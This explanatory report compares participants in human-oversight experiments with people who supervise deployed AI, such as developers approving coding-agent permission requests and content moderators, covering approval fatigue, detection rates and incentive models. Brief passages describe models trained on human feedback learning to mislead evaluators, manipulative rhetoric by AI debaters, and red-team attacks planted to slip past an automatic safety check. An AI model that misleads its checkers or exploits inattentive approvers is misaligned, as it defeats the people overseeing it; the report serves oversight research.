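# Study participants compared with the people who actually supervise deployed AI

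## Who checks AI output, in studies and at work

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces or does, to catch and correct errors or harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Hospitals and online platforms rely on it, and AI companies use human judgments to train their models. Many experiments on how well people do this work recruit participants over the internet for one short session. People who check AI for a living, or because an AI product prompts them to, work under different conditions. Whether a study's results also hold for them is a question of external validity.

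A study participant is someone researchers recruit to judge AI outputs in a setting created for the study. A deployed supervisor is someone who checks a working AI system as part of a job or while using it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do online tasks for pay. In a single session of about fifteen minutes, each participant did a practice round, read one debate in which two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective puzzle, and picked the suspect who seemed guilty. Participants received $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recruited about 690 people on the same site and paid similar rates, averaging between £10 and £20 an hour depending on the experiment.

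A developer who works with Claude Code supervises a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes software and runs commands by itself. In manual mode, the agent stops before many of its actions to request permission. The hundredth request of the day may appear while the developer is trying to finish a project. The command it shows is probably as harmless as the previous ninety-nine, and the developer can approve it with one keystroke. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the requests.

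### What counts as oversight

Some definitions of oversight would not count that developer as an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the more careful definitions. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues organised for specialists in AI, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

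"Deliberate" here requires an organisation to assign people to the role and train them for it, and nobody did that for the developer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise separates oversight personnel from the user who operates the system. But Gaube and colleagues also treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at once, like a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that chatbot providers already tell users to check the answers, while agents ask users to approve actions, so much of the burden of oversight falls on users whether or not anyone has prepared them for it. A wider sense of oversight that includes these users is better for a comparison with study participants, because whether a mistake gets through depends on who actually checks the output.

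The Dagstuhl framework divides the work into layers. The bottom layer is the task, such as finding a haemorrhage in a CT scan of the head, together with the AI tool, its users and the hospital around them. The framework places oversight above this and divides it into three kinds. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI-written report for one patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases together. For example, a designer may notice that the tool's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Each layer follows the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

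In this account, monitoring is a signal detection task. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong when much of the output is fine. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer then needs authority, skill, willingness and a feasible action. An online experiment typically covers only part of this. In the debate study, everything the participant may use is on the screen, and intervening takes only a click. The developer may not have the information at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a set-up script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

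### Five kinds of deployed supervisor

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos may stay on a platform. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, describes the job as sorting through content already flagged for potential removal. On large platforms, AI software does some of the flagging, and moderators check its output when they review what it flags. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated this process.

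Contractors who rate models compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these preferences to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to score highly. Other contractors are red-teamers, who try to make a system behave badly to find its faults. Firms do this work too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks planting synthetic attacks in coding sessions to see which ones Claude Code's automatic safety check would miss.

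Reviewers in companies and agencies approve, change or overturn what a system recommends, such as a ranking of job applicants, a decision on a welfare claim or a piece of code. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing an agent when they configured it and planned its task, before there was any output to verify. Clinicians check an AI reading of a scan, or a suggested diagnosis, against the images and what they know of the patient. End users check a chatbot's answers or the actions of an agent that works for them. These groups overlap. For example, a developer employed by a company is both an end user of the agent and a reviewer of its code.

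These groups also check AI output at different stages. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes oversight before deployment from real-time oversight of a system in use. It considers real-time oversight more consequential because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. Raters do much of their work before release, and red-teamers often do too, while clinicians, moderators and end users check a system in use. The timing changes the effect of a missed error. A clinician who overlooks a wrong reading immediately exposes one patient to it, whereas a rater who prefers a persuasive wrong answer contributes to a training signal, and the habit the model learns from many such ratings can affect everyone who uses it.

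In the debate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the kind of judgment that would supply training signals, so their participants stand in for raters. Applying the result to doctors or developers requires a larger inference.

### Four dimensions of comparison

Incentives are what a person gains or loses by catching an error and what they gain by being quick. Examples are a bonus for accuracy and a quota of items per hour.

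Approval fatigue occurs when people answer so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A fifteen-minute session leaves little time for it to develop.

Expertise is the knowledge needed to tell a wrong output from a right one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations usually give the oversight role either to domain experts, who can judge the output using knowledge of their own field, or to people specially trained to detect AI failures. A person's expertise can also vary with the task. Mitchell and colleagues mention the experienced programmer who is only partly an expert when using an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

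Accountability means having to explain one's decision to someone who can reward or punish it. For example, a senior radiologist may audit a junior one's readings. The debate study invited participants to explain their verdicts, but the explanation was optional and nobody's job depended on it.

### Detection rate, approval rate and base rate

Three figures recur in the evidence on oversight. The detection rate is the share of errors or dangerous actions that the checker catches. The approval rate is the share of all items that the checker accepts. The base rate is the share of items that contain an error. The table gives invented counts for two reviewers who each handle 1,000 permission requests.

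| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 9 | 1 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 1 | 9 |
| Safe requests rejected | 21 | 29 |
| Safe requests approved | 969 | 961 |
| Base rate | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Approval rate | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Detection rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

An approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. Reviewer A and Reviewer B both approve 97% of requests, the same share as real users of Claude Code, but A stops nearly every dangerous request and B stops almost none. Measuring detection requires knowing which items are bad, usually by planting a known mistake, called a seeded error, among real items. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) caught the planted command.

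How often a reviewer sees violations depends greatly on where in the process they work. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts on which Bluesky's moderation had already acted.

The difference probably affects performance as well as workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on inspection research to argue that people miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so a more accurate AI system can be harder to check because its errors are rarer. In an experiment, the researcher sets the base rate of errors. Every participant in the debate study knew that one of the two debaters was accusing an innocent suspect, whereas the developer doesn't know whether anything is wrong with the hundredth request. If rarity does reduce attention,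 studies with frequent errors will tend to overstate how many errors people catch at work.

### When checking pays

Checking takes time, and a simple model shows when a person who weighs only personal gains and losses would bother. Such a person checks an item if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the item contains an error, d the chance that checking finds it, L the checker's own loss if the error slips through, and c the cost of checking.

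At the debate study's rate of $18 an hour, a minute of the participant's time is worth $0.30. Suppose that one more minute with the debate raises the chance of a correct verdict by 20 percentage points (an invented figure, and a generous one). The only payment tied to being right was a $0.50 bonus, so that minute earns an average of $0.10. Here p × d is the 20 points and L is the bonus. The minute would have to add 60 points to break even. This assumes that the participant could earn the $0.30 elsewhere, and it ignores the value of protecting a reputation, which mattered because Liu and colleagues admitted only people with a 100% approval record on Prolific.

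The numbers in this example are invented. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful check would expose it half the time, and a missed one costs the developer $2,000 in lost work. Each check takes 30 seconds, or $0.50 at $60 an hour. The expected benefit, p × d × L, is 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $1.00, so checking is worthwhile, but only by $0.50 a request, and the benefit is slow to appear. At 100 requests a day, the developer spends 50 minutes daily on checking and meets a dangerous request about once in ten working days. If the employer bears most of the damage and the developer's share is only $200, the expected benefit falls to $0.10 and it makes sense for the developer to approve requests without checking. A developer who bears the full $2,000 loss but wrongly believes that only one request in 10,000 is dangerous would also estimate the benefit at $0.10.

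So the participant has a small L and a p that is hard to ignore, while the developer may have a large L and a p close to zero. These differences do not necessarily cancel out.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a fuller version of the calculation, in which the worker chooses how long to check. In its example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later, so each error caught saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, so it is worthwhile once the AI's error rate exceeds 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a well-informed worker checks longer the worse the AI is, and the share of work that goes out with an error stays at 0.85%. A better AI system therefore speeds up the work without reducing that share, until the system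 is good enough that nobody needs to check it.

Lijo remarks that someone other than the checker often bears the consequences of a missed error. In his own example, if the checker personally loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold for checking rises to 5/50, or 10%. The checker would then reasonably approve drafts that are wrong one time in twelve without checking them, although the organisation as a whole loses heavily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about code review: when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

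Lijo tested his predictions on AI reviewers, so his results are not evidence about people. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides support from human participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI assistant and accepted fewer of its wrong answers when accuracy paid more. The four dimensions fit into the inequality fairly well. Incentives and accountability affect L, expertise raises d, and fatigue makes each further check take more effort.

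Vasconcelos and colleagues leave trust and intrinsic rewards out of their account. Pride in careful work is one such reward, and it can lead a participant to read closely for ten cents. Habit can instead reduce checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving, rather than from weighing the risks. People can also be wrong about d. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents, ran tests and inspected outputs, but still failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it.

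Fear of blame is the hardest of these to fit into the inequality. It raises L for someone who might have to answer for a missed error, but rejecting an output is also risky, and the inequality has no term for that risk. The EDPS describes operators who don't override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Such a person may check thoroughly, suspect an error, and approve the output anyway.

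## Participants in published oversight experiments

Much of the experimental work on human oversight comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. Researchers need participants who know less than the AI and questions with known answers. These two needs largely determine who takes part and what they do.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

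*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first trial of sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The AI model knows more than the participants but less than the experts who could mark its answers. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. In this trial, existing answer keys took the experts' place.

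The team hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that pays at least $20 an hour, and offered no bonus for correct answers. Five of them answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialised knowledge. The other five answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question so that they could not read the whole story. Everyone answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then 100 others alone. The chatbot by itself, with a plain prompt, got about four in ten questions wrong. Participants who used it scored 75% on the exam questions and 77% on the stories, compared with 57% and 49% unaided. They beat the chatbot's best scores by about ten points.

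These ten people had more contact with the researchers than an anonymous crowd worker usually has. Each sent several pages of questions and comments, and the paper thanks them by name. They also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. By contrast, a moderator or developer who lets an error through may never hear about it.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the open conversation with structured argument. Both compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and judges did better with debate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and were less accurate as a result.

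In both studies, the researchers assigned consultants to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, see a limitation in this design. It supplies equal numbers of right and wrong answers to analyse, but participants who simply trust the consultant will be wrong half the time. People who check a capable AI system normally have good reason to expect it to be right, and that expectation may be what causes their mistakes.

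In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge an answer from a model that either had or had not yet been through developers' usual training on human feedback. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

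### Current experiments

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose participants for their mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims on the subject. Participants were more accurate after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI was right 75% of the time and participants knew that it was usually right. The first had 192 participants in the United Kingdom, all from Prolific. Each answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The session paid £18.16 and took a little over an hour, less than half of it spent on the questions. Nobody earned the additional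 £6 bonus, which was offered to anyone whose way of questioning the chatbot raised accuracy on other questions by ten points when an AI imitated it. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time with the chatbot. They would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the chatbot gave when the researchers asked it directly.

For the second study, the team wanted more committed participants and hired 106 UK freelancers through Upwork, a site for contract work. Each judged 48 answers from GPT-4 over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes per answer searching the web while recording their screen. The basic pay was $17.50 a question, or $840 in all. This was much closer to a job than a 15-minute session on Prolific. The rules allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer passed the work on to someone else.

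The extra effort helped very little. The group that received AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, while the group without them scored 74%. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers also averaged 73%. After searching the web, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. So longer sessions, better pay and access to outside sources are not enough by themselves to make participants catch the AI's mistakes.

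Liu and colleagues, by contrast, used a large sample and collected one verdict from each person. In most of their 68 debates, one side's argument contained a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The team had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure describes devices selected because they seemed likely to work, not rhetoric in general. Over all debates, participants picked the real culprit about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Speaking order made a larger difference than rhetoric. Accuracy was 63% when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

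The research plan included a $1 bonus for a correct verdict, but the team cut it to $0.50 for budgetary reasons. The size of such incentives can therefore depend more on budget than on any theory of what motivates careful checking.

*Looks Fine to Me* is the study that most closely resembles supervising an agent. Its participants came to a laboratory and wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their pulse. A coding agent wrote six short Python functions for each participant. Two were correct, two had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent defect, which the check did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

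Skill mattered here. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Those groups are tiny, but the pattern differs from the detective debates, where people who said they knew detective stories well did no better than others and possibly worse. Knowing Python can help a person check a Python function, but it is less clear how a taste for mysteries helps someone judge an argument about one.

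### A profile of the typical participant

The table sets out the five samples whose make-up matters most for a comparison with people at work.

| Sample | Recruited through | Pay | Work per person | AI output that was wrong | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues: 8 of 10 people analysed | Surge AI | At least $20 an hour, no accuracy bonus | 200 questions, 100 of them with AI | About 40% | No figures |
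| Recchia and colleagues, first study: 192 | Prolific | £18.16, possible £6 bonus | 4 questions in about an hour | 25% | No figures |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study: 106 | Upwork | $840 plus extras | 48 questions over several weeks | 25% | 76% held a degree |
| Liu and colleagues: 369 of 400 | Prolific | $4.50, plus $0.50 if correct | 1 debate in about 15 minutes | One of the two debaters | Asked, no figures |
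| *Looks Fine to Me*: 36 of 44 | Recruited for a laboratory study | Amount not reported | 6 coding tasks in one session | 4 of 6 functions | No figures |

Participants recruited through Prolific and Upwork worked remotely, but those in the coding study did not. The evidence that participants were college-educated comes from a single sample. In the combined group of Upwork freelancers and the ten people who worked without AI, 88 of 116 reported a bachelor's degree or higher, and nine gave no answer. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their education but published no breakdown. Bowman and colleagues describe their story questions as suitable for college-educated adults who are fluent in English, but this describes the questions, not the participants. The coding study reports ages and programming skill but no qualifications.

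The term "worker" also needs qualifying. Of the 400 people whose submissions Liu and colleagues approved, 43% had full-time jobs, 20% had part-time jobs, and 18% were unemployed and looking for work. Students, some of whom also belonged to the other groups, made up 28%. Participants lived in 35 countries, with the largest numbers in the United Kingdom, South Africa and Egypt, and their median age was 30. This international group has little in common with 106 British freelancers whom a project manager had chosen, although both count as online participants.

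Across the samples, participants are mostly young adults with good English. Where the papers report pay, it is about $20 an hour, and more for the Upwork freelancers. Most participants judge only a few items, about subjects in which they have no stake, and never deal with the consequences. Even the largest of these samples is only about a third the size of the one in Anthropic's experiment, which had 1,053 paid testers.

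Researchers also assume that participants lack specialist knowledge, but they don't always exclude people who have it. Recchia and colleagues planned to limit the Prolific study to people with no professional experience of medicine or law, but opened it to others because too many candidates dropped out. In the Upwork sample, 16 people had professional experience of medicine and 10 of law. The unaided score of 55% in the Prolific study suggests that few participants knew the answers in advance, so the assumption probably held well enough there.

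### Frequent errors and suspicious participants

The AI's errors are common in all of these experiments. Even in the two studies by Recchia and colleagues, which had the most realistic error rate, 25% of the answers participants saw were wrong. Participants who worked on code started with a defective function in four of six tasks.

There is some evidence that visible failures keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If scrutiny does fade after a single success, a developer whose agent has been right for days is probably much less alert than a participant who has just watched it fail.

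Participants also know that they are in an experiment, so they can reasonably expect a trap, which would be a strange thing to expect from their own software tools. After the first three coding tasks, the researchers showed everyone how their solutions had fared. One person then suspected that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice may explain part of the gain.

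The artificial setting can also lower effort. Another participant in the same study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more serious work more thoroughly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this indifference, which lowers the detection rate, from that of suspicion, which raises it. Laboratory detection rates are therefore not necessarily an upper limit on what people achieve at work.

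### How screening shapes the sample

Researchers remove careless people at several points, starting before the study begins. Prolific records the share of a person's past submissions that researchers accepted. Recchia and colleagues required at least 97%, and Liu and colleagues required 100%. The Upwork freelancers had to complete a small version of the task first, and the researchers hired those who seemed prompt, committed and cooperative.

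The next filter tests whether people understand the instructions. In the debate study, anyone who twice failed a question about the aim of the task could not continue and received no pay. Participants who passed had to open the speeches in order. Opening a speech started a countdown based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, and the next speech stayed closed until the countdown ended. This kept people on the debate for at least 61 to 83 seconds, depending on its length. Most people would need longer to read it properly, but the delay made it pointless to click straight through.

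After the session, Liu and colleagues excluded 29 people who had read faster than 400 words a minute and two who could not say what had happened in the story. Recchia and colleagues excluded Prolific participants who averaged under two minutes a question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and recruited replacements until they again had 192.

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines task allocation, which is related to oversight but distinct from it. Participants, recruited in the usual way through Prolific, played a manager who assigns projects either to an AI system or to a human worker. Each made 63 decisions in a session of 15 to 20 minutes and was paid $12 an hour. Participants were willing to give up some accuracy so that the human worker could have more enjoyable work.

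The researchers recruited 344 people for the first experiment and kept 200. Of the 144 they excluded, 107 (31% of those recruited) failed the quality checks, 17 had already entered another version of the study, and 20 were more than the study needed. A similar proportion failed the checks in a second experiment (275 of 905 people, or 30%).

Collins and colleagues excluded participants who left the study window for a minute or more in total, or who switched away from it five times. They also excluded those who failed the comprehension quiz three times, hardly moved the mouse, or ticked a hidden box that only a bot would be likely to find. A developer who reads email while an agent runs, or a reviewer who takes a phone call halfway through a case, would fail the window check every day, but their decisions still take effect.

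The effect on a measured detection rate is easy to work out. Let q be the share of checkers who are inattentive, A the detection rate of the attentive ones, and B the detection rate of the rest. If everyone handles the same number of items, the detection rate for the whole queue is

(1 − q) × A + q × B

A study that screens out inattentive participants measures only the detection rate of attentive people, A. If a share q of the people working a real review queue are inattentive and detect errors at a lower rate, B, the study overstates the queue's detection rate by q × (A − B). As an invented example, suppose that attentive people catch 60% of errors, inattentive people catch 20%, and 30% of reviewers are inattentive. The study would report 60%, but the queue's actual rate would be 48%. The gap grows if inattentive reviewers also work faster. If each of them reviews twice as many items as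 an attentive reviewer, they handle nearly half of the items, and the queue's detection rate falls to about 42%.

The formula gives the direction of the bias from screening but not its size, because the real values of q are uncertain. Some of the people who failed the checks in the allocation study may have been bots, or people who let an AI system answer for them, and neither has an exact counterpart in a radiology department. Employers also do some screening when they hire, train and dismiss people. Attention also changes over time, so some people who pass a fifteen-minute attention filter would drift in the third week of the same work.

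Screening can also exclude the strongest participants. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each of two groups of five, because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the AI. The researchers thought one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they could not rule out cheating. Including them would have raised the average unaided scores from 57% and 49% to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion makes sense for a study of people who know less than the AI, but it hides the fact that one in five people recruited through ordinary hiring did not need the AI's help on these tasks.

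If screening for attention removes the same kind of people from both conditions of a study, the difference between the conditions is still informative, at least for attentive people. Applying the study's detection rate to a workplace is more problematic. Screening may also overstate how much a new oversight method would help in practice, because a checklist or a second argument can help only those who read it.

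### The case for these samples

The strongest reason to run oversight experiments this way is control. Liu and colleagues could keep the facts of a case and the opening speeches constant, rewrite only one side's later arguments, and attribute the change in verdicts to the rewriting. Doing this with live medical or welfare decisions would expose patients or claimants to deliberate distortion.

Known answers matter almost as much, because they let researchers identify the errors that participants miss. Detective stories come with solutions, and researchers who put a silent defect into a function know where it is. At work, errors that everyone missed leave no record. But relying on known answers limits experiments to a narrow kind of task. Choosing between two answers, one of them correct, resembles much rating work, but it is not much like checking a long report in which three sentences are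 misleading.

Cost is another constraint. The debate study spent $1,800 on basic pay for 400 completed submissions. The Upwork study spent nearly $90,000 on basic pay for 106 people, although it produced about 5,000 judgments rather than 400. Researchers who want hundreds of independent judges will find it hard to pay for a study like the Upwork one, and harder still to hire specialists.

The last argument is that participants in the sandwiching design represent anyone, experts included, who may one day have to supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. They are not meant to represent today's clinicians or moderators. A participant with no legal training who judges an AI's answer about contract law is already in that position, and the researchers can look up the correct answer afterwards. On this view, a sample of specialists would not serve the experiment's purpose.

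That argument holds only if participants depend on the AI, and a later analysis raises doubts about whether the first ones did. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues and found that, on exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. This rule beats both the person and the chatbot as long as each knows things the other does not, and it takes no skill at spotting bad answers. It will work less well as models learn more. Hard questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern does not prove that people used the rule. But when Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know, the advantage over the AI disappeared.

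Study participants resemble some deployed supervisors more than others. A contractor who rates answers on unfamiliar subjects is fairly close to a Prolific participant in knowledge, though not in hours worked. A radiologist can use years of training to contradict the AI, and studies with novice judges were not designed to model that expertise.

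## Surveys and interviews of content moderators

Content moderators' education looks much like that of participants in oversight experiments. In *I've Seen Enough*, the 166 international moderators had an average age of about 28, and 80.7% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 76% of the people in the Upwork study by Recchia and colleagues. If the two groups differ in how well they catch errors, the moderators' working conditions are a likelier reason than education. Moderators make hundreds of decisions a day under quotas, and their employers score each person's accuracy.

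### One video's path through the queue

Suppose someone posts a video of a street fight with a caption in a regional dialect. A classifier, a program trained to sort content into categories, flags it as probable violence, or another user reports it. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses language models to remove items from the review queue when the company is sure they break no rule. This video stays in the queue, and a moderator, who usually works for an outsourcing company, watches it, often at double speed. The moderator looks for a matching rule in the platform's guidelines, then removes the video, makes it less visible or leaves it up.

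Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed 11 people who did content moderation and related work at TikTok's London office. If reviewers there disagree about a post, a quality analyst decides who was right. A user whose post is removed can appeal. On Meta's platforms, people still make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). These decisions may also become training data, since Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

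Moderators supervise AI by deciding what happens to flagged items, auditing earlier decisions, hearing appeals and producing the labels used to train the next model. A moderator who handles flagged items can overrule the classifier's false alarms, but sees a violation that the classifier missed only if a user reports it or someone checks a sample of unflagged posts.

### Pay, pace and secrecy

UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by an international federation of trade unions, draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. It describes how platforms largely determine the rules, tools and performance measures, while outsourcing companies employ the moderators. These companies compete for contracts worldwide, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) quotes the labour researcher Mark Graham on how easily clients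 can move the jobs elsewhere.

Moderators' pay varies widely. Of the international moderators in *I've Seen Enough*, 78.8% earned $30,000 a year or less, whereas 58% of the 19 American moderators in the same paper earned at least $90,000. The London workers earned £23,000 to £25,000, below the London Living Wage of £28,860. Former moderators in Kenya said they had earned $1.50 an hour reviewing material for Meta, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian. Participants in the detective debates earned twelve times that rate. Many of UNI's interviewees depended on productivity bonuses, which made up as much as half their pay.

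The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports the workload of moderators in India, and infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* gives a figure for a Meta contractor in Barcelona. The table lists these with the London quotas. Except for India, the times per item are averages over eight hours without a break.

| Workplace | Workload | Time per item | Accuracy target |
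|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India | About 1,500 items per 8-hour shift | 15–20 seconds | At least 95% |
| TikTok London, earlier quota | 1,000 videos a day | 29 seconds | Above 90% |
| TikTok London, later quota | 172 videos an hour | 21 seconds | Above 90% |
| Meta contractor in Barcelona | Up to 400 images a day | 72 seconds | No figure |

The 95% target comes from *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers who studied the Indian moderators. Gebrekidan's report had union backing, and UNI has an interest in publicising bad conditions, but the London pace is close to the pace university researchers found in India. A moderator in India has to decide on more than 60 items in the 20 minutes that an Upwork participant spent on one answer.

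Employers also track the utilisation rate, the share of a shift that moderators spend in the moderation system. In London, even toilet breaks lower it. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of African moderators, describes a TikTok moderator who finished his videos early and then kept refreshing an empty queue to keep his rate high. The rate measures activity at the screen, whether or not the moderator is checking anything.

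Non-disclosure agreements forbid many moderators from naming the platform they work for, the location of their office or the kind of content they see. Abdelkadir and colleagues did not recruit any current Meta moderators, because Meta's new site was secret and its staff might have come under scrutiny for taking part.

### What the scores reward

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare against. On a platform, the closest thing to one is often another reviewer's opinion, so the score measures agreement between reviewers.

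On the items that most need human judgment, the accurate decision can differ from the one a quality analyst would agree with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderator from the region is 90% sure the caption in dialect calls for violence, but guesses that only 30% of quality analysts would recognise this. Removing the video would then match the analyst's verdict 30% of the time, and leaving it up would match 70% of the time. A moderator who wants a good score should therefore leave it up, disregarding the local knowledge that justified hiring them.

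High targets increase the pressure. If a moderator and an analyst are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no decisions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To agree 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 97% of the time, or both would have to make the same mistakes. They may well be that accurate overall if most items are easy, but on the hard ones a moderator can reach agreement faster by learning what analysts usually decide. After an error, some of UNI's interviewees had to rewatch the same disturbing material until they gave the judgment their employer considered correct.

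A moderator can also score well without detecting any violations. In a queue like the random Bluesky posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, a moderator who approved every item would agree with a perfect auditor 97.3% of the time, which is above the Indian target. Approving everything would miss the target in a queue of flagged items, where violations are more common.

Scores expose people who click at random, and moderators can dispute a verdict. But at TikTok's London office, three scores in a row below 90% lead to a performance improvement plan, which one former moderator described as a way of letting people go. In the inequality p × d × L > c, the moderator's personal loss, L, comes from disagreements that an audit finds, rather than from the harm a video does. The quota raises c, the burden of checking, because at 172 videos an hour, one extra minute on a difficult case puts the moderator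 about three videos behind.

Interviews in India suggest that such pressures change decisions. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in depth, and Chatterjee observed some of the work through screen sharing. Moderators favoured items they could assess quickly and delayed complex ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps, while making it less visible (de-ranking) took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. One 28-year-old audio moderator said they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time", The Conversation reports. According to the University of Queensland, harmful posts stayed online and innocent ones came down as a result.

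The same moderators relied on automated tools that pick out forbidden words, because this was faster than judging the posts themselves. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, but it can happen even when people don't trust the machine. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus gave moderators an AI tool to help with decisions. According to Neil Seghier, a doctoral researcher interviewed by infoLibre, the most optimistic of them thought it was right half the time, and the most hostile, usually the longest-serving, thought it was always wrong. People who distrust a tool may still follow it if disagreeing takes longer. If so, giving them more time will do more good than warning them that AI makes mistakes.

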